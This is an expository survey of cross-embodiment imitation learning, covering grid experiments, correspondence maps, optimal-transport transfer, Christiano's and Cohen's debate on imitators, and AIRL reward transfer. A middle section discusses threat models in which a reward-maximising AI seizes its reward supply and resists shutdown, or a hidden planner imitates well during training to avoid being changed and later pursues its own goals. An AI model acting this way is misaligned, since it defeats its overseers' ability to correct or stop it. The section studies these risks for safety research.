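In the river experiment, a river three cells wide lies between the learner and the goal. Each step in the river carries a penalty of 0.2, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The mentor walks along the bank and then crosses eastwards. The learner, which again has the diagonal moves, cannot copy the mentor's first step into the water.

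Without repair, the learner went into the river at first, concluded that it could not make the mentor's step, and then avoided both the river and the goal. With repair, it wandered around the same area, losing points, until it found a bridge, and then quickly settled on the best route. The solitary learner found the goal only once in ten runs.

Translating the mentor's route literally would have been a poor solution. Replacing each east move with a north-east move and a south move would keep the learner in the water for six steps, and the total penalty of 1.2 would exceed the reward for reaching the goal. Three diagonal steps in the water incur a penalty of 0.6, and the learner can make up the lost ground on the far bank. The learner can discover this because it has a reward function as well as a mentor.

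### How the differences are spread out

Price and Boutilier also proposed a rough measure, called *fracture*, of how much the differences between two agents hinder the learner. They mark every state in which the mentor's best action differs from the learner's, count the steps from each to the nearest state where the two agree, and take the average. Twelve isolated states of this kind, each one step from agreement, have a fracture of 1. If the 12 states instead form a single corridor with agreement just beyond both ends, the distances rise from 1 at each end to 6 in the middle, and the fracture is 3.5. The learner in the corridor has to go much further without guidance.

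They tested four layouts with fractures from 0.5 to 6, in which the mentor and the learner had reasons to take different branches of a series of loops. The higher the fracture, the more the learner had to explore to find its own best route. These disagreements came from different penalties, not different moves, and each setting had only ten runs, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular number. The fracture also can't be used in advance, because computing it requires the learner's best policy.

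### The correspondence problem

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn were studying the general form of this difficulty in the late 1990s. Roboticists call it the *correspondence problem*. Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020), in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, describe it as the question of how one agent can produce behaviour similar to what it perceives in another when their bodies and dynamics differ. In its simplest mathematical form, the expert passes through states s₁, s₂, …, s_T, and the learner has to choose actions that take it through states ŝ₁, ŝ₂, …, ŝ_T so as to minimise

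Σₜ d(sₜ, ŝₜ)

where d measures how different two states are.

How well the learner imitates the mentor depends on d. Suppose the mentor walks nine cells east along the bottom row while the learner alternates between north-east and south. After nine moves, the learner has advanced five columns and is one row too high. This is a poor imitation if d compares their positions at the same moment, but a perfect one if only the final position matters and the learner may take as many moves as it needs. Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues show the same ambiguity in robot arms, where one arm can put its hand exactly where the expert's hand is while another, with fewer joints, matches the overall pose better.

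They also remark that IRL resolves the correspondence problem implicitly, because a reward function can carry over to a different body. On the grid, this works when the actions differ, since a learner rewarded for reaching the bottom-right corner will eventually find its own 27 moves. But it can use that reward only because it shares the mentor's cells. Price and Boutilier assume that the two agents' states match, and mention that constructing such a match is an important problem in itself.

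### When a policy carries over

In the grid experiments, the learner works out its own policy and uses the mentor only as a guide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, ask when it could use the expert's policy directly. Call the expert's policy π_y. The learner needs a map f from its own states to the expert's, and a map g from the expert's actions to its own. Together they give the composite policy

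π_x = g ∘ π_y ∘ f

which works from right to left. The map f translates the learner's state into an expert state, π_y gives the action the expert would take there, and g translates that action into one the learner can perform. If a learner's east and west buttons are the wrong way round, for example, f leaves every cell as it is and g swaps the two buttons.

Kim and colleagues prove that this works if the two decision processes have enough structure in common. They call a state and an action an optimal pair if some optimal policy reaches that state and takes that action there. An *MDP reduction* from the learner's process to the expert's consists of a state map φ and an action map ψ, both from the learner's side to the expert's, that satisfy the following conditions:

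1. If φ(s) and ψ(a) are an optimal pair for the expert, then s and a are an optimal pair for the learner.
2. For every optimal pair of the expert's, some learner state maps to its state and some learner action maps to its action.
3. For these pairs, it makes no difference whether one acts first or translates first: P_y(φ(s), ψ(a)) = φ(P_x(s, a)), where P gives the next state.

The maps can merge states. For example, a reduction from a cart that balances a pole to a pendulum on a fixed pivot can ignore the cart's position and speed and keep only the pole's angle and rotation.

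By their Theorem 1, if φ and ψ are a reduction, and g maps each of the expert's optimal actions to a learner action that ψ maps back to it, then g ∘ π_y ∘ φ is optimal for the learner whenever π_y is optimal for the expert. To prove this, note that an optimal expert policy chooses only optimal state-action pairs. By the choice of g, the learner's state and action map to one of these pairs, so by the first condition they are an optimal pair too. The learner's policy therefore chooses only optimal pairs, which makes it optimal. The theorem applies to finite processes without randomness and requires a technical condition on how policies move between states.

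### Trying the theorem on the grid

Price and Boutilier match each cell to itself. The second condition then requires some learner action to correspond to the teacher's move east, and the third requires that action to take the learner one cell east. None of the learner's four moves does this, so there is no reduction.

A different matching of cells works better. Let x count columns from the left and y count rows from the bottom, both starting at zero, and let φ send (x, y) to (x, y − x). If the learner moves north-east, from (x, y) to (x + 1, y + 1), the corresponding mentor cell changes from (x, y − x) to (x + 1, y − x), which is a move east. Similarly, south-west becomes west, while north and south stay the same. On a grid without edges, each of the learner's moves now corresponds exactly to one of the mentor's moves.

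However, the copied policy takes the learner to the wrong place. Suppose the mentor goes down the left edge and then along the bottom. The learner also goes down the left edge, but then makes nine moves north-east to the top-right corner. It stops there after 18 moves, nine rows above its goal. Each of those moves lies on one of its shortest routes to the goal, which need nine moves north-east and 18 south. But the map pairs the mentor's goal with a corner that is worth nothing to the learner. Because the map preserves how the agents move but not what counts as success, it isn't a reduction between the two tasks.

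No other map can match the two agents' positions at every move. In the experiments, an agent that reaches the goal goes back to the start. After 27 moves along its best route, the learner is at the start again, while the mentor is nine moves into its second trip, so the map would have to pair the learner's starting cell with two different mentor cells. A designer could choose f so that the mentor's policy gives the right move in each of the learner's cells, but would already have to know the solution.

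The obstacle is that g must map each action to a single action. If g could translate "east" into a pair of moves, the learner could match each cell to itself and reach the goal in 27 moves, as long as it ordered each pair to stay on the grid. Price and Boutilier use bridges to make this kind of translation, and cite Nehaniv and Dautenhahn for the idea that two agents may correspond through sequences of actions when single actions don't match.

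Even where a reduction exists, someone has to find it, and the first condition depends on what is optimal for the learner, which the learner doesn't yet know. Kim and colleagues address this with *alignment tasks*, for which they have demonstrations from both the expert and the learner. If a person and a robot have both been recorded walking and jumping, a program can learn the maps f and g from those recordings and then apply them to a task that only the person has demonstrated. To learn the maps, the program adjusts them until the composite policy agrees with the learner's demonstrations and a discriminator can't distinguish the translated behaviour from the expert's.

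In simulations with pendulums and jointed arms, the maps it found had on average about a seventeenth of the error of the next-best method. Demonstrations translated with these maps were about as useful as demonstrations from the learner's own body, and the learner needed no practice on the new task. Some of the pairs, such as arms with two and three joints, may not satisfy the definition exactly, so the method can work somewhat beyond the cases the theorem covers. However, the learner must already have good demonstrations of related tasks. Kim and colleagues also accept that no useful map exists if a task depends on a joint the learner doesn't have.

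### Matching the shape of behaviour

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen, Stuart Russell et al., 2021) does not use the alignment tasks. Its method compares the distances between states in the expert's behaviour with the distances between states in the learner's, so it never has to compare an expert state with a learner state. Two triangles can be compared in the same way, by measuring their sides without laying one on top of the other.

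Let z and z′ be two state-action pairs from the expert's trajectory, and w and w′ two from the learner's. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* between the two trajectories is the square root of

min over u of Σ |d_E(z, z′) − d_A(w, w′)|² · u(z, w) · u(z′, w′)

where d_E and d_A are distances on the expert's side and the learner's, and u(z, w) is the degree to which the calculation matches z with w. The sum is small if pairs that are far apart for the expert are matched with pairs that are far apart for the learner. After each attempt, the learner computes the best matching and penalises each of its own state-action pairs for its share of the mismatch. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reduces the penalty.

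The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs no correspondence, but it cannot distinguish a path from its rotation or reflection, because the distances within the path stay the same. Suppose the mentor walks five cells east, and the learner has the diagonal moves. Walking five cells north produces the same set of distances, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero. Walking north-east scores worse, even though it takes the learner partly east, because it makes every distance 1.41 times as long. The measure also ignores the order of events, so the same path in reverse can match just as well.

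The paper's theorem reflects this limit. Suppose the learner's world is an exact copy of the expert's under some transformation that preserves distances, with the same rewards, transitions and starting positions. Then the policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance has the same shape as an optimal policy, but is not necessarily optimal itself.

With a single demonstration, the method solved a mirror image of the expert's maze, where the geometry makes any policy of the right shape optimal. It also transferred a swing-up from a pendulum to a pole on a cart, although the two systems' states differ in number of dimensions. In the hardest test, a two-legged "walker" imitated a simulated cheetah and learned to run either forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed.

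Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy. But somebody then has to decide that running forwards is the right result, because the shape of the cheetah's behaviour doesn't determine that. A small amount of reward can supply the missing information. In two further experiments, they added a reward for reaching the end of the maze or for keeping the pole up for ten steps. These rewards were too rare for a standard reinforcement learner to learn anything from. With the added reward, the method did about as well in the maze as a learner with a demonstration from its own world.

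### A few demonstrations from the learner's own side

A more recent approach gets the missing information from the learner's own recordings. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes plenty of data from another body, with 400 expert runs and 2,000 of mixed quality. The data from the learner's own body consists of one run labelled as expert and an unlabelled pool of 60 or 101 runs, most of them random behaviour but between one and ten of them expert. The learner cannot practise and has no reward function or alignment tasks.

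The algorithm, AdaptDICE, clones only actions from the learner's own recordings, so the learner never has to perform the other body's actions. It makes two estimates of which recorded actions are worth copying. For the first, it trains a classifier on the learner's own data to tell the labelled run from the pool. For the second, it translates the learner's states and actions into those of the other body and looks up how good they would be there. It trains the translation to keep these values consistent from one step to the next, which doesn't require the two bodies to move in the same way. It then weights each recorded action by a mix of the two estimates, favouring whichever seems more accurate. Because the true errors are unknown, AdaptDICE judges accuracy against its own current estimate.

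Chu and colleagues tested AdaptDICE on three simulated running or hopping bodies, which they altered to make the learners, and on three tasks in which one model of robot arm learned from another. They also tested versions that used only one of the two estimates. These are the average scores over five runs:

| Task | Estimate from own data | Estimate from the other body | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,534 | 2,039 | 2,290 |
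| Ant | 3,922 | 1,048 | 3,673 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | −2 | 4,171 |
| Block lifting | 11.9 | 4.3 | 38.5 |
| Door opening | 58.1 | 60.1 | 139.5 |
| Table wiping | 13.9 | 2.9 | 19.7 |

The data from the other body clearly helped with the HalfCheetah, the block and the door, though the HalfCheetah's score varied widely between runs. In table wiping, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs. On the Hopper and the Ant, the learner did slightly better on average without that data.

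AdaptDICE beat three earlier methods on all six tasks. One of those methods, the Gromov-Wasserstein method, learned almost nothing. Chu and colleagues suspect this is because it treats symmetric behaviours as equivalent. However, they had to adapt it to fixed recordings from its original design for a learner that can practise, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do under its original conditions.

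A single labelled run is far less than Kim and colleagues require, but someone or something must already be able to do the task with the learner's body. On the grid, the run would be a recording of the 27 moves. More unlabelled data from the learner's side also helped. When Chu and colleagues enlarged the HalfCheetah's pool from 101 runs to 505, 500 of them random, its average score rose from 4,171 to 10,106.

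## A robot that stacks blocks more slowly than a person

Price and Boutilier's learner could not make all of its mentor's moves, but it had its own reward for reaching the corner, so it could look for another route. A learner that only imitates has no such goal. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers what happens when an imitator can't match the person it is copying, using the example of a robot that can stack blocks, but only slowly.

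### The appeal of a copycat

The post describes an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. Christiano calls it a copycat. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plan to take over the world unless its user would.

A system that maximises a reward offers no such assurance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to a bear that does tricks for fish. The fish are enough to control a cub, but a full-grown bear can take them. A capable enough AI could similarly take control of whatever supplies its reward and then try to stop people from switching it off, whereas a perfect copycat would do this only if its user would.

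It isn't obvious what "in its situation" means, since the user has two hands and the AI may have a gripper and a camera. Christiano proposes that the user operate the AI by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the AI's. The user may still notice things that the AI's sensors miss, so the AI has to predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings.

Robots already make movements that a person would find very hard to steer by remote control. Christiano suggests giving the user a second AI as an assistant, which handles the basic movements while the user decides how to string them together. The copycat learns to imitate the user and the assistant as a single system.

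### Ninety-five successes and five collapses

In the block example, a person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the person knocks the pile over after adding the second block. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. How often should the robot succeed in stacking the blocks if it is to imitate the person as closely as possible?

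A common measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum covers every outcome x that P can produce. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P ever produces an outcome that Q never does. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The two directions generally give different answers.

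Let H be the person and R a robot that stacks slowly with probability p and fails otherwise. From robot to human, the divergence is

D(R‖H) = p · ln(p/0) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/0.05)

The person never stacks slowly, so the divergence is infinite unless p is zero. If the robot fails every time, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Minimising it therefore favours a robot that always fails, even though the person nearly always succeeds.

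From human to robot, it is

D(H‖R) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/(1−p))

which is infinite whatever p is, because the robot never stacks fast. This measure can't tell a good robot from a bad one.

If the designer compares only success and failure, not the time taken, a robot that succeeds in 95% of trials matches the person perfectly. The table compares that robot with one that always fails.

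| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly in 95% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that person and robot do the same thing in separate trials | 5% | 0.25% |
| Divergence from robot to human | 3.0 nats | Infinite |
| Divergence from human to robot | Infinite | Infinite |
| Chance that an observer of one trial guesses correctly who did it | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Divergence from robot to human, success or failure only | 3.0 nats | 0 |

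Christiano also says that always failing makes the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the person. For an observer who makes a single guess, the two robots are equally easy to spot. The measure behind Ho and Ermon's adversarial training also depends on how sure the observer can be. By that measure, the robot that always fails is harder to distinguish from the person, with a divergence of 0.59 nats against 0.66 for the other robot.

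The designer gets a useful robot by leaving time out of the comparison, but that means deciding that speed doesn't matter, and reward functions are meant to express decisions of this kind. If the designer compares only whether the pile stands at the end, a robot that knocks a coffee cup off the table while reaching for the blocks also matches the person perfectly. The designer then has to add the cup to the comparison, along with anything else the robot might damage. The result is a list of what matters, much like the features a designer has to choose in Abbeel and Ng's method.

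It also undermines the imitator's main advantage. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never did. Christiano concludes that nobody can guarantee that an imitator won't do anything its user wouldn't, and that such a guarantee would be undesirable for a robot like this one. The robot's behaviour will depend on how its software approximates a target it can't reach. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising either the outcome, as in IRL, or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But maximisation has its own dangers, so he also looks for ways to repair imitation.

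Remote control would solve the problem if the slowness came from the robot's arm, because the person would be moving the same arm and would also take 10 seconds. Remote control wouldn't help if the arm were fast enough but the program made the robot stop and look after every block, because the person would have the same action space as the program but more skill.

### Getting the person to stack slowly

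Something similar happens in Christiano's video game, where the learner, Arthur, chases stars he can't collect so that the evaluator, Eva, will take him for human. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano suggests that the human expert, Hugh, should find out which behaviour Eva uses to recognise him as human. Hugh can play the game and see when Eva guesses "human", or read her classifier's weights if it is simple enough. He then stops collecting stars, and Eva has to find another difference between him and Arthur.

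*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a general procedure. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Arthur doesn't know what the task is and only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh always does the task, but tries to make Eva mistake his attempt for Arthur's. So the demonstrator, Hugh, discards moves that Arthur can't make, whereas with Price and Boutilier's feasibility test the learner discards them.

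At first, Eva recognises Hugh by how fast he stacks the blocks. Once Hugh slows down to 10 seconds, she can no longer use the time, so she checks whether the pile is standing. Arthur can then pass for Hugh only by stacking the blocks. If Hugh sometimes fails by accident, Arthur should fail as often as he does.

Suppose Hugh stacks fast in 94% of trials, stacks slowly in 1%, and fails in 5%. The robot can only stack slowly or fail. To minimise the divergence from robot to human, it copies Hugh's one-to-five ratio of slow stacks to failures. It therefore succeeds in one trial out of six, whereas it would never succeed if Hugh never stacked slowly.

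The game ends when Eva can't distinguish the other two, Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. If Eva can recognise success, Arthur learns the task whenever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do it, meaning that both can do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. The intersection can be much weaker than either of them. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection can't move at all.

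The intersection fails if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing the task into two sets, one for Hugh and one for Arthur, and neither player can learn to succeed with a method from the other's set. Eva can separate walking from crawling this way, but not fast stacking from slow stacking, because Hugh can slow down.

Christiano thinks the procedure keeps much of the copycat's safety because the AI systems try only to win a guessing game, and Hugh alone chooses how to achieve something in the world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will lose the round. To save labour, Hugh would take part in only a few decisions after training, some chosen at random and some because another system suspects a mistake. In those cases, Arthur's proposed action is put on hold while Hugh proposes his own without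 seeing it. Eva then guesses which is which. Arthur always chooses the action that would do best in such a round, whether or not one takes place.

Hugh can look like Arthur only if he understands how Eva tells them apart. That is easy with a star or a stopwatch, but with a large neural network he might need explanations from Eva or help from other AI systems. In the video game, he might control his character with commands such as "move to point X", so that its path doesn't look distinctively human.

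### Cohen's replies

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about plain imitation. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer and showing them pictures, videos and files. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that happens in between is an observation. A program learns their policy from the record, and its designers freeze the program once they are satisfied. Cohen asks whether many such programs, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

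In the discussion below the post, he replies to *Against mimicry* that he doesn't see why a good approximation of ideal prediction would fail to do what people want. Such a predictor minimises the divergence from human to imitator, and it will learn any human ability it is capable of learning. He accepts that the robot may fail if it has too few examples or a poor approximation. He regards the complaint that people really want the blocks stacked as simply a wish for a safe AI that solves the task by any means.

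For the robot as Christiano describes it, Cohen's measure is infinite whatever the robot does. That changes if the robot has even a tiny chance of matching the person. Suppose it finishes in 3 seconds in one attempt out of 1,000 and in 10 seconds in all the others. If it makes an attempt in a fraction q of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest, the divergence from human to robot is

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.001q) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / (1−q))

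This is smallest when q is 0.95, so the robot tries to stack the blocks as often as the person succeeds. Cohen's measure gives the right answer here without anyone having to tell the robot that speed doesn't matter.

But Cohen's measure can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the pile collapses in the other 999 attempts because the robot is hurrying, and the robot also has a careful method that always works in 10 seconds. Only hurrying produces a fast stack, so the measure favours hurrying every time, and the robot fails in 99.9% of trials. Whether the measure gives the right answer depends on what happens when an attempt to copy the person fails.

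In Cohen's set-up, the program can type anything the people can type, but their skills can still differ. Suppose the people solve a kind of puzzle 95% of the time and otherwise type "I give up". Under Cohen's measure, a program that knows what the answers look like but can't solve the puzzles would offer a solution 95% of the time and nearly always be wrong. If the divergence were measured in the other direction, the program would almost always give up, which is less useful but also less misleading.

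Cohen also thinks meeting halfway seems to combine the worst of both approaches, or at least to do no better than imitation. He is right that the intersection can't do more than Hugh or Arthur, but in the block example it does better than plain imitation because it produces a robot that stacks the blocks. Christiano hopes to exceed human ability in another way, by having Hugh use earlier AI systems as assistants when he demonstrates.

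### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen later worked out a cautious imitator in mathematical detail. Most guarantees for imitation learning assume that the environment can start again after each episode, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it watches. At each step it considers only the models that are still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

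π(a) = min over these models m of m(a)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose two models of the person stacking blocks are still plausible. One predicts success in 95% of trials and the other in 90%. The imitator stacks the blocks in 90% of trials, knocks them over in 5%, and asks the person in the remaining 5%.

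Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator is in charge. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients leave if they notice that the recommendations no longer follow the usual pattern. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of some 12,000 recommendations, and no client left.

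They also limit the divergence from imitator to demonstrator, the direction that made the block robot fail every time. This divergence heavily penalises anything the demonstrator would never do, so it is the right one for ruling out disasters, but it also rules out stacking the blocks slowly.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator and the imitator have the same set of actions, that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, and that the demonstrator is always available to answer. The block robot violates the first assumption. If it dropped the fast stack from its options and used the leftover probability to ask for help, it would call the person in 95% of trials and knock the pile over in the other 5%.

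Developers also use the divergence from learner to imitator to restrain the learner during reinforcement learning, as with the penalty that kept Baker and colleagues' Minecraft program close to its clone. If an action has probability p under the imitator, always taking it produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A robot mistakenly rewarded for collapsed piles could knock over every pile with a divergence of 3 nats, because the person knocks over one pile in 20. Even always taking an action that the imitator would take once in a million times produces a divergence of only about 14 nats.

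Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this restraint is unreliable for an advanced agent. In a new situation, an open-minded predictor can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to strange actions, and the agent can take them with only a modest penalty. The cautious imitator would be a better basis for the penalty. If one plausible model gives an action zero probability, the minimum is zero and the penalty is infinite. But the 2024 version of the paper says that nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator in practice. It also acknowledges that its negative results concern an idealised predictor that no real system implements.

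### Would an imitator threaten human survival?

Cohen still thinks that an advanced imitator without the added reinforcement learning would very probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people too well to do that.

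Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which describe how some part of the program might take over its behaviour. The researcher David Krueger has suggested that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might settle on it and pursue the goal to extremes. They reply that the idea the learner settles on has to fit all the recorded behaviour, and nobody in the recordings takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A program clever enough to do that should be able to tell the two ideas apart.

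Krueger and Cohen had already argued about this under the 2019 post. Cohen pointed out that an ideal predictor would immediately reject the idea that the human planned to such an extreme. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure that it applied to neural networks, which might learn to plan all at once and learn the limits of human planning only later, leaving a dangerous period in between. A proof about ideal predictors can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how networks learn.

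Another worry, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the network might contain a planner with its own goals. The planner would imitate well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part of the network would have to do the imitating. During training, the planner would only approve that part's output, and a component that always approved would do just as well. Training would therefore tend to remove the planner or put its capacity to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the design of the network.

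Cohen and Hutter also discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a program able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. They accept this, but say that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. If the program predicts which emails a person would send to order some computers, no emails are sent until someone connects its output to an email account. This distinction is less reassuring when developers have already made that connection.

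Matthew Barnett raised a more basic objection to the core argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Grilo (2024), *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which shared the preprint. He agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that no human has ever been able to take control of humanity, so the historical record doesn't show what people would do if they could. Vasco Grilo replied that most people's appetite for wealth and power levels off, and that a good imitator's would too. Someone with 10 million dollars usually doesn't take great risks to get 10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

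Barnett's objection is much stronger against the claim about control than against the one about extinction. He is fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, and that an imitator of them would be dangerous. Grilo thought such people were unlikely to have the money to train the most powerful models. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore depends on who the demonstrators are, and gives less reason to rule out tyranny than extinction.

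Barnett thinks the main reason to expect imitators to be safe is that they won't be very powerful, which he considers a poor safeguard in the long run. Other researchers have seen the same limit as a drawback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only in speed and consistency, and predicts that imitation will lose out to other methods in the longer term. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that there is no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies.

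People who want to use imitators for something important usually plan to overcome this limit with speed or numbers. Cohen did so in 2019, and *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a person fast enough that it would in effect be a superhuman alignment researcher. Each keystroke might be one that the person would have typed, but no person has ever worked at a hundred times normal speed beside a thousand copies of themselves. Comparing single replies with the person's would not reveal any problem with what the group did as a whole.

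Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore requires more than that the program and the people use the same keyboard. The program must also be skilled enough to reproduce what the people do, including their successes, and the recordings must cover situations like those it will face. The comparison between program and person must include whatever could make the program dangerous, such as its speed or the number of copies. If the program can't match the people in some respect, "a good imitation" has no fixed meaning, and we can no longer work out what an advanced imitator will do from the prediction that it will be a good one. For the block robot, a good imitation could mean stacking the pile in 10 seconds or knocking it over every time.

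## A simulated ant with disabled legs: does a reward transfer better than a policy?

Christiano's robot would stack the blocks in 10 seconds if its designer rewarded it for every standing pile, because that reward doesn't depend on how fast a person works. This is the main argument for inferring a reward function instead of copying a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, studies how to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour. The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, quotes their view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On Price and Boutilier's grid, for example, "reach the bottom-right corner" fits on one line and still holds if somebody adds a wall. A policy needs an entry for each of the 100 cells and may lead into the new wall.

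Because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives as clearly as possible. Such a reward explains the demonstrations, but it may produce the wrong behaviour when the agent's body or environment changes.

### Training on four legs and testing on two

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forwards to test how well rewards transfer. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to run by training on the true reward function, which the learners were not given. After all the learners had trained on the intact ant, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked.

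One learner copied the demonstrator's policy using Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning. It did nearly as well as possible on the intact ant, and kept the same policy in the damaged body. Other learners inferred a reward function using a new method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), then practised in the damaged body to find a policy that did well by that reward. The reward could depend on both the state and the action in one version, and only on the state in the other.

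In a second test, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, the way round was on the left. After training, Fu and colleagues moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. The table gives the average scores over five runs, as the benchmark site Wizwand lists them in *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*. Higher scores are better.

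| What the learner used after the change | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Inferred reward over states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Inferred reward over states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

Only the reward that depended on state alone transferred. In the maze, it worked almost as well as the true reward. On the ant, it produced a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations, which Fu and colleagues describe as turning round and crawling backwards. This closed only about half the performance gap between the copied policy and the true reward, but with the other two methods the ant didn't move forwards at all.

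The copied policy was not trained in the damaged body, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to imitation. But the lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because the learners with a reward over states and actions were trained in it too and did about as badly.

### Two rooms and two buttons

A small example shows how a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail after a change. A robot moves between a hall and a charging dock. It earns 1 point for each step in the dock and nothing in the hall. In either room, a green button takes it to the dock and a red button takes it to the hall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is always to press green. The return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the dock and 9 from the hall, where the points start one step later.

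*Reward shaping* adds a bonus to each step. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each room, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything except the first Φ cancels. The total depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada published this result in 1999.

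Now let Φ be 10 for the dock and 9 for the hall, the best possible return from each room:

| Room | Button | True reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Green | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Hall | Red | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dock | Green | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Dock | Red | 1 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −0.9 |

The shaped reward no longer depends on the room. It assigns 0 to green and −0.9 to red, and it explains the demonstrator's behaviour as well as the true reward does.

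Suppose an electrician then swaps the wires, so that green leads to the hall and red to the dock. With the shaped reward, the robot keeps pressing green and never leaves the hall. With the true reward, it learns where the buttons now lead and presses red. The shaped reward fails because it attaches the bonus for reaching the dock to pressing green. If the robot recalculated the bonus from the room it reached, red would be worth 0 and green −0.9, and it would press red.

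### Separating the goal from the old dynamics

AIRL produces a reward of this kind if nothing restricts it. In Ho and Ermon's method, the discriminator has nothing useful left to pass on once the learner imitates perfectly, because it gives every action a probability of 0.5. Fu and colleagues therefore build the learner's own policy into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

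D is the estimated probability that the expert rather than the learner produced the pair. When the two behave identically, D must be 1/2, so f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If the expert goes left 90% of the time, the reward is about −0.1 for going left and −2.3 for going right. A learner with this reward copies the expert's choices, so in the altered maze it heads for the blocked side.

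To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

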